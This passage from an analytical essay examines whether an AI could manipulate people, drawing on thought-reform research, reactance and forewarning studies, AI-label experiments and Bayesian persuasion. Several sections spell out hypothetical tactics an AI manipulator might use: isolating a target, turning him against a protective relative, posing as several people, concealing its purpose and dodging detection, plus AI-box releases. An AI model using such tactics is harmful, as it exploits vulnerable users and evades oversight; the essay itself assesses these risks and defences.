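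Lifton describes eight themes in such environments and treats the first, milieu control, as the one the others depend on. The rest are staged events that seem spontaneous ("mystical manipulation"), a demand for moral purity, constant confession, a doctrine that nobody may question, a language of stock phrases, the reinterpretation of personal experience to fit the doctrine, and the group's claim to decide who deserves to exist. Several of these extend control beyond mail and newspapers to a person's own thinking. For example, a prisoner who wanted to hear both sides of a political question learned to dismiss the wish as "bourgeois mentality".

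Lifton also describes people who stop trusting the group but can't escape it. They become expert at reading cues and anticipating what the group will want next. The target then does much of the predicting. The authorities don't need to know what Vincent will say tomorrow if he is working hard to guess what they want to hear.

### Where feedback comes in

Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners for the US Army, divided the process into three stages. In the first, "unfreezing", the prison weakens whatever supports a prisoner's existing views. Schein's *Brainwashing* (1960) lists hunger, sleeplessness, the loss of all contact with home, and humiliation by cellmates who refuse to describe him as anything but a "criminal". In the second, "changing", the prisoner comes to see some of these cellmates as sincere people who have found a way out of the same situation, and starts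 to judge his own past by their standards. In the third, "refreezing", the new views become integrated with his other beliefs and relationships. Schein thought that how long a change lasted depended partly on whether people at home supported it.

Feedback is most important in the second stage. A prisoner might rewrite his confession half a dozen times or more, and he learned from each rejection that he hadn't yet found what the authorities wanted. Meanwhile the leader of his cell reported on his progress and received advice on how to handle him, in Vincent's case every day. A prisoner's cellmates corrected him faster, within minutes. Schein writes that the group gave the prisoner rapid "feed-back" on whether he was on the right track.

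The group's size also made up for its poor knowledge of the individual. Schein argued that at least one of several cellmates was likely to see through any defence a prisoner tried, and that at least one was likely to resemble him enough to win his sympathy. If each of eight cellmates independently had a 20% chance of seeing through an evasion, the chance that at least one would do so is 83% (1 − 0.8^8). An AI that makes dozens of factual claims in one conversation has a similar advantage, because each claim is another chance to persuade.

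However, a group can use feedback to steer only what it can observe. Lifton found that repeated confession, which was meant to reveal what a person really thought, turned into a performance, and that people gave up small secrets to protect larger ones. Vincent said of his own new beliefs, "You are not absolutely convinced, but you accept it." The problem also appeared across China. Schein reports that nearly every visitor was struck by how alike people looked, spoke and acted, yet a burst of criticism followed when Mao invited it in his "Hundred Flowers" speech. Years of correction in study groups had apparently changed what many people said more than what they believed.

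### How many prisoners changed?

Captors in the Korean War used a milder version of thought reform on far more people. Chinese and North Korean forces captured about 7,100 Americans, and about 2,700 of them died in captivity. Of the roughly 4,400 survivors, 21 refused to go home, or about one in 200. Even that figure may overstate the number of converts, because a prisoner who had informed on others had reason to fear a court martial if he went home.

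The camp authorities had plenty of milieu control. They separated officers and sergeants from the other men, removed any new leaders who emerged, and planted informers so that prisoners stopped confiding in one another. They delivered only those letters from home that contained bad news or nothing important. But they had no groups of sincere converts to place the Americans in, and their lectures were crude. One lecturer told an audience of Americans that very few people in their country owned cars. Schein found "virtually" no ideological conversion. His judgement had a broad basis, since Schein and others carried out nearly 4,000 psychological assessments of returning prisoners, according to Hamilton (2023).

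The authorities were much better at getting prisoners to do things. Between 10% and 70% of the American prisoners collaborated at least once, depending on what counts as collaboration. They signed peace petitions, made radio broadcasts and in some cases confessed to germ warfare. Schein thinks most of them were trying to survive, and often didn't realise how the Chinese would use what they had done. Albert Biderman, another psychologist who studied these prisoners, explained the confessions similarly. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman*, he argued that the men said whatever would stop interrogators from isolating them, freezing them or keeping them awake.

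Western civilians in Chinese prisons were treated more like Vincent. Schein, Schneier and Barker began the research for *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) because some of these prisoners arrived in Hong Kong saying that they really had been spies and that their captors had treated them leniently. Schein estimated that perhaps 50 Westerners at most underwent thought reform at full force, and said that lasting conversion was rare even then. Some who left prison as believers later wondered how they could have believed such things, while others wavered for years or stayed convinced.

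Three or four years after his 25 Western subjects were released, Lifton counted only one as a true convert. Most of the others had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. With a sample this small, the true conversion rate could be as high as about one in five, even if his subjects were typical. Lifton also thought that nobody who had been through the process ever completely lost its picture of the world, or the fear and guilt that came with it. Thought reform therefore had lasting effects on many people, but it rarely produced the lasting conversion its designers wanted.

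The locked-door calculation describes what prisoners did better than what they came to believe. With a 1% chance of giving in each day, almost every prisoner would have given in after three years in a cell. Many did confess in that time, although Schein notes that some apparently never made a damaging confession, but very few became Communists. The daily chance of real conversion must have been close to zero for most of them, or must have fallen as they learned to say the right things without believing them.

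### Guests who were free to leave

The Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, became the best-studied coercive group that did not lock people up. It invited young people to residential workshops, the first lasting two days and later ones longer. According to The Spectator (1984), hosts never left a guest alone and showered each one with compliments. In San Francisco, they gave the sociologist Eileen Barker a rose for being "beautiful person of the weekend".

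Barker studied the church in Britain for her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). In *Stepping Out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), she recalls that she needed about two years to get access on her own terms, with independent funding and a full list of British members from which to sample at random. She interviewed them for eight hours or more, lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. BRIN, a catalogue of British surveys on religion, lists her samples as 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend.

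About 1,000 people went to one of the church's overnight programmes in 1979. The Spectator's review of the book reported that 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and that 4% were full-time members two years later. Another summary of Barker's data puts these figures at 8% and slightly under 4%. In both versions, at least 90% of guests didn't join, and more than half of those who did had left within two years.

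Critics of the church reply that 4% is a remarkable result for a weekend. They point out that only about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and that those people then returned to their families and jobs, while the church's recruits gave up their former lives. The church did ask more of people, but those who agree to spend a weekend with a religious movement have already shown more interest than most of a crowd at a rally.

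The psychiatrist Marc Galanter's smaller study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), followed guests through a 21-day series of workshops. Of these guests, 71% left after the first two days, another 20% left later, and 9% joined. Those who stayed past the first two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who didn't. But the guests who joined were no more convinced than those who left later, and felt no closer to the group. They did have weaker personal ties outside it.

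Galanter's result suggests that belief alone did not keep guests in the group. If two guests were equally persuaded by the third week, the one with a close family would go home. The retired teacher's daughter pulls him away from the fund in the same way when she doubts it. If a swindler got him to stop discussing money with her, that would be milieu control on a small scale, and it would weaken her influence even if the swindler had no better argument for the fund.

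### The dispute over "brainwashing"

From the 1970s onwards, researchers argued bitterly over whether groups like the Unification Church brainwashed people. Barker pointed out that about nine in ten people who went to a workshop didn't join, and a technique that overpowered the will should not fail that often. Dick Anthony, a psychologist, and Thomas Robbins, a sociologist, objected that Lifton's and Schein's prisoners had been held by force, whereas recruits to new religions could leave. They thought people mostly join because the group offers something they were already looking for.

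The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version of the idea. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he argued that the useful question is how a group makes leaving so hard, emotionally and otherwise, that members feel unable to go. He quotes another sociologist, Stephen Kent, who thinks brainwashing helps a group keep members but not recruit them. If so, low recruitment figures are no evidence against brainwashing. Low retention is better evidence against it, and Barker's figures show that the church had a weak hold on most of its British recruits, though they don't rule out a strong hold on the few who stayed.

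Schein's definition falls between the two sides. In a passage that the Cult Education Institute cites, he wrote that prisoners underwent unusually intense and prolonged persuasion that they could not avoid. On this account, force keeps people from leaving, and the persuasion itself is of a familiar kind. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes similar persuasion without force. Galanti, an anthropologist, spent three days at a church camp in California under an assumed identity. She didn't find the brainwashing she had expected, but subtle social pressure influenced her more than she had thought possible.

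A choice can also be the result of manipulation. Church members told Galanter that about half of the new recruits in the early 1970s had joined through deception. A student who accepts a dinner invitation without knowing that a church is behind it has chosen to go, but the church has still manipulated her.

The figures so far don't show whether these groups convert people or select them. If 4% of guests become full-time members, the workshop may have changed them, or it may have attracted people who would have joined some such group anyway. Galanter's weakly tied joiners fit both explanations. Schein's prisoners are a better test in one respect, because they didn't volunteer. Nearly all the successful conversions came from the Peking prison, where the staff were more skilled and motivated, which suggests that treatment had an effect. But the Peking prisoners may also have been easier to convert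 from the start, because foreigners there had often seen an orderly Communist takeover, while those elsewhere had seen the brutality of land reform.

A randomised waiting list would give a much clearer answer. Organisers would offer workshop places to a random half of applicants, and researchers would trace everyone two years later. If 4% of those with places had become full-time members of the group, and 1% of the others had ended up in it or in something comparable, a study with about 420 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Barker's list of applicants was nearly twice as long as the 840 or so this requires. To test milieu control in particular, organisers could let a random half of the guests ring home every evening. To test Zablocki's claim, researchers would need to compare members whom the group happens to send to isolated centres with members whom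 it sends to centres near their families. If isolation keeps people in the group, those at isolated centres should leave more slowly.

### What could an AI do through text?

Schein and colleagues drew up a long checklist of the prison conditions that might explain why some prisoners changed. It includes physical and social conditions, such as food, sleep, heat, pain, the number and attitudes of cellmates, and contact with the outside world, as well as activities, such as writing an autobiography, keeping a diary, studying, and criticising oneself and others. An AI with only a text channel could ask a person to do any of these activities, but it could not directly control the physical and social conditions.

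An AI would do some of these things better than the prison did. Many people already tell chatbots about their worries, so an AI could get something like a confession without demanding one. It could respond within seconds, at any hour, whereas Vincent's cell leader waited for instructions. It could also play several people who agree with each other, and make one of them resemble the target. However, a target who asked to meet them would discover that they don't exist.

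But a person talking to a text-only AI can still leave. In the calculation at the start, a man with a 5% daily chance of leaving for good gives in only one time in six. The AI can't lock him in, so it has to persuade him to isolate himself, for example by making him distrust a friend or by keeping him talking through the evenings when he used to go out. If it cut his daily chance of leaving from 5% to 1%, his chance of ever giving in would rise from one in six to one in two, even though the AI understood him no better and argued no more persuasively.

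Such an AI must first achieve milieu control by persuasion, and at each step the man may refuse or a relative may notice. Early successes could make later ones easier, since someone who sees fewer friends hears fewer objections. The Unification Church is a better comparison than the Chinese prisons because its guests could leave. It still housed them for whole days, with a timetable and a friendly member always at their side, and it kept about one in 25.

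The comparison changes if the AI controls more than text. An AI that filters someone's messages and news, manages his bank account, and decides whether he keeps his job or his flat would have several of the powers in the first part of Schein's list. It could withhold a daughter's letter, as the camp guards did. It might get a good deal of compliance with no more skill at persuasion than the guards, who got petitions and broadcasts from men they had failed to convert. How much a person depends on an AI for money, housing and contact with others may therefore be a better guide to what it could make him do than how well it can predict him.

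## What happens when people notice they are being steered?

The prisoners in the Chinese cells knew that their captors wanted to change them, but the retired teacher may not know this about the swindler. If he found out, he might behave quite differently. Suppose she expects her next remark to raise his willingness to invest by 10 units. If he notices what she is doing, his willingness may rise by only 4 units, stay the same, or fall by 4 units, or he may hang up.

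These reactions are often all called "resistance", but they affect someone who steers by feedback very differently. If the target responds less, the swindler needs more time. If he doesn't respond at all, she has to find another tactic. If he moves the opposite way, every push sets her back until she notices, and if he hangs up, she loses her chance.

### Anger and counter-argument

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. *When Visual Communication Backfires* explains that, in this theory, a person who believes he is free to do or think something experiences reactance when something threatens that freedom. Reactance is a motive to get the freedom back, and he acts on it. The threat can be social pressure, including an attempt to persuade him. Brehm expected the motive to be stronger when the freedom matters more.

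*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists several freedoms that persuasion can threaten, including the freedom to disagree, to change one's mind, and to avoid taking any position. A swindler who demands a decision tonight threatens the teacher's freedom to avoid taking a position, even if the teacher has nothing against the fund. He can restore that freedom by refusing, but he might also do it by deciding that the swindler is a fool, or by encouraging a friend to turn her down. Reactance therefore doesn't always change a person's opinion of the offer.

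Researchers usually measure reactance by asking people how angry a message made them and how negative their thoughts about it were. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, for example, viewers reported how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry they felt, and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable. According to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supported treating reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts.

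Reactance is correlated with weaker persuasion, but the link is modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports correlations with persuasion of −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts, which account for about 5% and 3% of the differences in persuasion between people. Even these figures may overstate the effect of reactance, because people who disliked the advice from the start may have been both angrier and harder to persuade. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages because earlier research disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion.

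Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model explains how people can resist persuasion without being angry. People learn which tactics persuaders use from their own experience, conversations with friends, and commentary on advertising. *Sensed but Not Told* describes the model's main claim as that people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic. If the teacher has read that fraudsters invent deadlines, "the offer closes tonight" gives him a reason to distrust the swindler instead of a reason to hurry. But this knowledge protects him only against tactics he has learned to recognise.

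### What a warning does

Forewarning experiments test what happens when people know that a persuasive message is coming. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled studies in which researchers warned people up to 15 minutes before a message that opposed their views. It measured the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. If the standard deviation is 20 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.38 is about 8 points.

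In 17 studies, warned people ended up 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded, on average, than people who received the same message without a warning. In the seven studies that allowed a comparison with people who had received no message, warned people still ended up, on average, 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position. The warnings seem to have weakened persuasion without reversing it, though the seven studies varied so much that the average effect in similar studies could be zero or slightly negative.

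A few experiments did find a true reversal. In two of them, by Petty and Cacioppo, participants wrote down their thoughts between the warning and the message. They ended up about 0.75 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

Warnings worked best when the subject affected people directly. Six experiments varied how much the subject mattered to people, for instance by telling students that an unwelcome university policy would start either soon or years later. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the subject was important to people and by almost nothing when it wasn't. This suggests that a warning would help a man deciding about his savings. But in three experiments the effect disappeared when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message.

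Wood and Quinn concluded that a warning helps people resist persuasion mainly by prompting them to think of arguments for their own side. They thought reactance explained the results less well, because announcing an intention to persuade produced about the same resistance as describing the message, even though it should threaten people's freedom more.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

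The best-known evidence that people move away from the view they are being steered towards comes from corrections of false political beliefs. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler that made the idea famous in 2010. Participants read a mock news article with a real quotation from President Bush, which implied that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Some versions added the findings of an official report that he had neither stockpiles nor a programme to make them. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that he had the weapons than conservatives who didn't.

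This result was inconsistent from the start. According to *Processing political misinformation*, Nyhan and Reifler found the effect in 2005 but not in 2006, when the correction moved conservatives towards the truth. They suggested that this was because the war had become less important to conservatives by then.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on many more issues. In an early version of their work, which Poynter (2016) reported, they tested 36 issues on 8,100 people and found backfire on only one, the Iraqi weapons. The later version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), covers 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and reports no backfire. Most corrections worked even on people with strong political views. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections had a significant effect on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83%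 among conservatives.

Researchers have also suggested that a correction may backfire because repeating a myth makes it more familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* found only one clear demonstration of this, in an unpublished manuscript. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 study in which corrections had increased false beliefs about vaccines, and found no backfire.

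Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) describe a continuing debate over whether the backfire effect exists in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*. Researchers who reported that corrections backfire by challenging people's politics found this only in subgroups, and the subgroups differ from study to study. Chance could easily produce this pattern. A researcher who checks ten independent subgroups in which a correction does nothing has about a 22% chance of finding a significant backfire in at least one (1 − 0.975^10).

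The failed replications are strong evidence that people seldom move in the opposite direction when corrected, but weaker evidence about manipulation, because a participant who reads a correction hasn't necessarily noticed anyone trying to steer him. The forewarning experiments come closer to testing manipulation, and their participants also mostly moved less rather than in the opposite direction.

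### Telling people about the AI

Several recent experiments have tested whether people resist an AI's persuasion if they know more about it. Earlier studies of AI labels gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured changes in opinion rather than judgements of the arguments. They gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift,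 although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that had secret instructions to persuade them with facts (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Some saw a prominent label saying the content came from an AI. Others saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. People moved 12.6 points without any label, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and card.

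The label alone probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had. They hadn't fully grasped the AI's purpose, even though the researchers had introduced the conversation to everyone as coming from a campaign that supported the policy.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a more general warning. They told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have motives besides accuracy and may selectively present one side of an issue. In the second of their two experiments, they also told some participants which way the model would argue. The table shows how much each label or warning changed the average shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale.

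| What people learned | Setting | Effect on the shift, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this | Written message, US | +0.1 (−1.7 to +2.0) |
| You are talking with an AI | Conversation, UK | +0.1 (90% interval −2.0 to +2.1) |
| It is an AI, and these are its instructions | Conversation, UK | −6.8 (−9.2 to −4.4) |
| AI models may try to persuade you | Conversation, US, first experiment | −1.8 (−2.9 to −0.7) |
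| AI models may try to persuade you | Conversation, US, second experiment | −3.2 (−6.5 to 0.0) |
| The same, plus which way this one will argue | Conversation, US, second experiment | −3.5 (−6.9 to −0.1) |

Orchinik and Rand estimate that their warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. That interval understates the uncertainty. When they pooled the results in points, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so they can give different results. The model also usually argued against people's starting positions, so some of the 8.4 points may just be extreme first answers moving back towards the middle. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

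Both studies suggest that people resist more when they think about an AI's purpose than when they merely know it is an AI. In the British experiment, the card made people argue back more and rate the chatbot as more manipulative, but it did not make them significantly angrier. This result fits the persuasion knowledge model and Wood and Quinn's account of forewarning better than the idea that people resist out of anger, to defend their freedom.

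Learning about a persuader's purpose afterwards may help less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book using a chatbot or ordinary search results, and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers later revealed which books the system had been promoting and let people decide again. Where the chatbot had actively tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Perhaps most people liked their book, and with a dollar at stake, few had much reason to reconsider.

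### Half strength or reversed?

If noticing only halves a person's response, a manipulator who uses feedback can usually still succeed. In the earlier model, closing 99% of the distance to the target would take about 44 steps instead of 21. The teacher would have more time to talk to his daughter or lose patience, but if he stayed, he would still end up near the swindler's target.

However, the average response can halve without each person's response halving. In the British experiment, the average would also have fallen from 12.6 points to 6.3 if three-quarters of people had moved 12.6 points in the intended direction and the rest had moved 12.6 points the other way. The trials can't rule this out, because they measure only averages. The difference is crucial to a manipulator who needs one particular person, because repeated attempts could wear down someone whose response has halved but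 would drive away someone whose response has reversed.

She would therefore want to detect a reversal early. This is easy when people argue back, because they tell her what has gone wrong. In the British experiment, people who had seen the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who hadn't, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0. But everyone had to send at least two, and participants in a paid study have less reason to leave than the target of a real campaign. A polite person who has privately turned against the fund is harder to detect.

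If the teacher always did the opposite of what she recommended, she could advise him not to invest. But the evidence that reverse psychology works dependably is weak. True reversals are rare in the forewarning studies, and later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect. Even if a quarter of people reversed as strongly as the rest complied, advising everyone against the fund would make them less willing to invest on average. She would have to know which people reverse, and the known cases don't follow a consistent pattern. She might instead say that the fund is closed to new investors. Reactance theory gives this milder tactic some support, because a forbidden option often becomes more attractive.

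The forewarning studies suggest another way to exploit people's defences. In 20 studies, people who expected a persuasive message shifted their views towards it before it arrived, by 0.37 standard deviations on average. The shift was 0.71 when they expected the message to come from an expert, and it largely vanished if the researchers cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people gave way in advance so that they wouldn't feel gullible later. A swindler might tell the teacher that the fund's chief economist will ring on Thursday and that hardly anyone says no to him, then ask for a signature on Wednesday. This tactic could easily fail, because in three studies people moved away from the expected message when the subject mattered to them personally.

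She would do better to warn the teacher about somebody else. Once he has begun to favour the fund, she can tell him that his daughter will try to talk him out of it and that the daughter is thinking of her own inheritance. Forewarning strengthens people's resistance most on subjects that matter to them, and here it would make him more resistant to the one person trying to protect him.

### Would he notice at all?

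In the disclosure experiments, researchers gave people accurate information about what the AI might do or was trying to do. A manipulator wouldn't provide that information, and it could lie if it had to make a disclosure. *Sensed but Not Told* points out that when a system adapts to each user, a disclosure can reveal that it is adapting without revealing when or how. The teacher may know that an AI chooses its words to suit him and still not know whether it chose this morning's compliment for that purpose.

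A more capable manipulator would probably be harder to notice. It could avoid tactics that people have learned to recognise and invent new ones. It could also monitor the teacher for suspicion and switch to harmless conversation when it saw any. Softer wording would help, since PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* describes a meta-analysis in which commands made people feel more threatened than suggestions with words like "could" or "consider". But the manipulator couldn't rely on a simple formula, because the number of forceful features in a message didn't predict how strongly people reacted.

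An invented deadline or a declaration of love may be easy to recognise, but it may also influence people much more than a slightly slanted summary does. If the only tactics that go unnoticed are weak ones, the manipulator must choose between moving slowly and risking discovery. Nobody knows how severe this trade-off would be for a superintelligence. Discovery also doesn't always prevent manipulation. In the AI-box experiments, every gatekeeper knew that the AI player wanted to be released, and some still agreed to release it.

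People also have to decide how far to trust their own suspicions. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations from an AI are manipulative, and the teacher notices 16 of them but also wrongly suspects 98 of the 980 honest ones. Only 14% of his suspicions are correct. After enough false alarms he may well start to ignore them, and if he acts on them all, he will reject a lot of sound advice.

One person cannot notice some kinds of steering. If an AI recommends a certain fund to 55% of its users when an impartial adviser would recommend it to 50%, no single conversation will look wrong. An auditor would need to compare about 780 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. This check would catch an AI that slants its advice to everyone, but not one that slants it only for the teacher.

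## Which limits hold however able the manipulator is?

A clever enough manipulator might get past some of the defences discussed so far, such as spotting a familiar trick, but other limits follow from logic or probability and hold however able the manipulator is. The simplest is that nothing a manipulator says can change the behaviour of a person who would do the same thing whatever anyone said to him.

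### Refusing in advance

Suppose the retired teacher never invests in response to a phone call. His chance of investing is then zero whatever the swindler says. She can predict his response perfectly, but this gives her no control over him.

The rule is hard to keep. Some AI-box gatekeepers were certain they would refuse to let the AI out and then gave in. A rule is safer if it doesn't depend on willpower, for example if the teacher's bank won't make a large transfer until his daughter has signed too. The rule must also cover every act that would serve the manipulator. For example, a guard who would never unlock an AI's door doesn't protect anyone if he would build any machine the AI designed.

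Someone who needs an adviser gives up a lot by refusing its advice. Suppose an AI's financial advice saves the teacher £2,000 a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that it will talk him out of £100,000. Ignoring the AI would cost him £2,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of £1,000. If he instead refused to put more than £5,000 a year into anything on the AI's word, he would keep most of the benefit and cut the expected loss to £50. A narrow refusal like this sacrifices little when the dangerous acts are few and easy to recognise. It is much harder for a minister who consults an AI on every decision, because the AI might be trying to influence any one of them.

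### The average of a listener's beliefs

A person who does listen also has some protection, if he is rational and knows how the speaker chooses what to tell him. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. The judge is initially 30% sure that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if she becomes at least 50% sure. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the full results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

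Her belief may rise or fall, but across the possible results it must average 30%. If she expected the investigation to leave her more convinced on average, she should be more convinced already. This limits how often the prosecutor can succeed. Let p be her starting belief, t the belief at which she acts, and q the chance that she ends up at t or higher. Those cases add at least q × t to the average, and the remaining cases can't add less than zero, so:

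p ≥ q × t, and therefore q ≤ p ÷ t

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, no investigation, however ingenious, can get the prosecutor a conviction more than 60% of the time. He reaches this limit with an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of these 60 defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict each of them.

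The limit is much tighter for claims that people find unlikely. If the teacher thinks the fund has a 1% chance of being sound and would invest only at 50% or more, the swindler can get him to invest at most 2% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.5). Out of 1,000 such funds, ten are sound, and she can get him to invest in those ten and at most ten of the 990 unsound ones, or about 1%.

Talking for longer doesn't raise the limit. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that letting the prosecutor order more tests after seeing the first results changes nothing, because he could have included them in his original plan. The same is true of a conversation in which the swindler adjusts to everything the teacher says. The chance that the teacher's belief ever reaches 50% is still at most 2%, so waiting for the best moment to ask for his signature doesn't help her.

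The limit is lower when a person has more to lose. Someone who would gain £10,000 if the fund is sound and lose £100,000 if it isn't should invest only if he is at least 91% sure (100 ÷ 110), which cuts the swindler's limit from 2% to 1.1%. But the limit doesn't protect someone whose starting belief already meets his threshold. It also applies separately to each reason for acting. Suppose the teacher would sign if he became 50% sure of any one of ten unlikely stories, and he starts by giving each a 1% chance of being true. The limit is then 2% for each story and 20% for all ten combined.

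### Why real listeners may fall outside the bound

The bound depends most on the listener knowing how the speaker selects information. Suppose the swindler tells the teacher seven true facts in the fund's favour, and he treats each one as doubling the odds that the fund is sound. The odds rise from 1:99 to 128:99, which raises his belief from 1% to 56%. If she can find seven such facts about any fund, she will succeed every time instead of 2% of the time. If the teacher knew that she could always find seven, he would learn nothing from hearing them.

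Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude this tactic by assuming that the sender can't distort or conceal the results. The assumption is reasonable for an American prosecutor, because the law requires him to disclose evidence that favours the accused. It is unreasonable for a swindler or an AI trying to mislead someone.

People may also start from different beliefs. The judge's beliefs average out to her own starting belief, which may be wrong. If 60% of defendants are in fact guilty, the same investigation will lead her to convict about 77% of them (60% plus three-sevenths of 40%). *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. If both start with the same beliefs, no experiment the politician could run would raise the bureaucrat's effort on average. According to Kamenica, a sender whose beliefs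 differ from the listener's can nearly always gain something in cases like this.

Finally, the bound limits only what a manipulator can do by changing beliefs. Kamenica distinguishes influencing behaviour through information from changing someone's incentives or making an act easier. A blackmailer changes his victim's incentives, even if the victim believes nothing false. A swindler who befriends a lonely man may not change the man's opinion of a fund, but may make him willing to invest with less confidence in it.

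These gaps are large, and the first covers much ordinary fraud, so the bound poorly describes how well people resist manipulation now. It is more useful as evidence that people would gain a lot from knowing how an adviser selects its facts.

### What is listening worth?

The judge's verdicts are no less accurate if she ignores the prosecutor's investigation. If she ignores it and acquits everyone, she is right about the 70 innocent defendants in every 100. If she follows it, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is again right about 70. If the investigation always revealed the truth, ignoring it would mean 30 fewer correct verdicts in every 100.

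In this model, listening can't make a rational person worse off on average, because she can always ignore what she hears. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves the same for a listener with a particular bias in how she updates her beliefs. It also compares a sender who knows about the bias with one who wrongly thinks the listener is rational. The listener does better with the informed sender in one example and worse in another, so a sender's accurate understanding of the listener doesn't always harm her.

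Since the prosecutor needs the judge to listen, the judge can set conditions for listening. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes a listener who announces that she will ignore the sender unless his method of choosing signals meets her standard. Suppose the judge will consider only investigations that make her right at least 90% of the time. The prosecutor's best option is then to incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and only ten innocent ones, and his conviction rate falls from 60% to 40%. The judge still benefits from the investigation, but he manipulates her much less. This works only if she can check how he designed the investigation and he believes that she would otherwise ignore him.

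Even a slight burden of listening can have a similar effect. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) studies a sender who gradually reveals information to a listener who finds listening burdensome. The sender's ideal plan fails because it leaves the listener with nothing to gain from waiting. However small the burden, one possible outcome is that she expects to learn nothing useful and decides at once, so no persuasion takes place. To keep her listening, the sender has to tell her more of what she wants to know. This protects busy people better than lonely ones, who may enjoy the conversation for its own sake.

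### What can feedback replace?

So far, we have assumed that the prosecutor knows the judge's starting belief and how sure of guilt she must be to convict. A sender who has many chances to persuade doesn't need this knowledge. Researchers measure the effect of lacking it by the sender's regret, which is how much less she achieves than she would have with the best plan.

*Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues) considers a sender who faces a series of listeners. An adversary chooses each listener's preferences from a known list, and the sender doesn't know which preferences were chosen. If she learns them afterwards, her average regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. If she sees only what each listener did, it falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/5). Leaving constants aside, 10,000 rounds would reduce her average regret to 0.01 in the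 first case and about 0.16 in the second, on a scale where 1 is the most she could gain in a round. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) later achieved the faster rate in the second case too.

In other papers, the sender lacks different information. Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, give the example of a platform that recommends videos from a new channel without knowing how often the channel's videos are good. Their algorithm tracks every rate of good videos that fits the evidence so far, and makes only recommendations that a rational user would follow whichever of those rates is true. Its total regret grows roughly as √T, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, by Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), the sender knows the least. She knows neither the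 listener's preferences nor how likely each state of the world is, and sees only what the listener does. Her total regret still grows only as about √T.

This is strong theoretical support for the reply from feedback, since a sender who starts out knowing nothing about a listener can end up doing almost as well as one who knew everything relevant. But she only approaches the best result that the bound allows, so if the bound is 2%, she approaches 2%. The result also assumes that the listener responds in the way that suits him best every round, never tries to mislead her, and keeps coming back. These conditions fit a platform with millions of users much better than a swindler who wants one man's savings.

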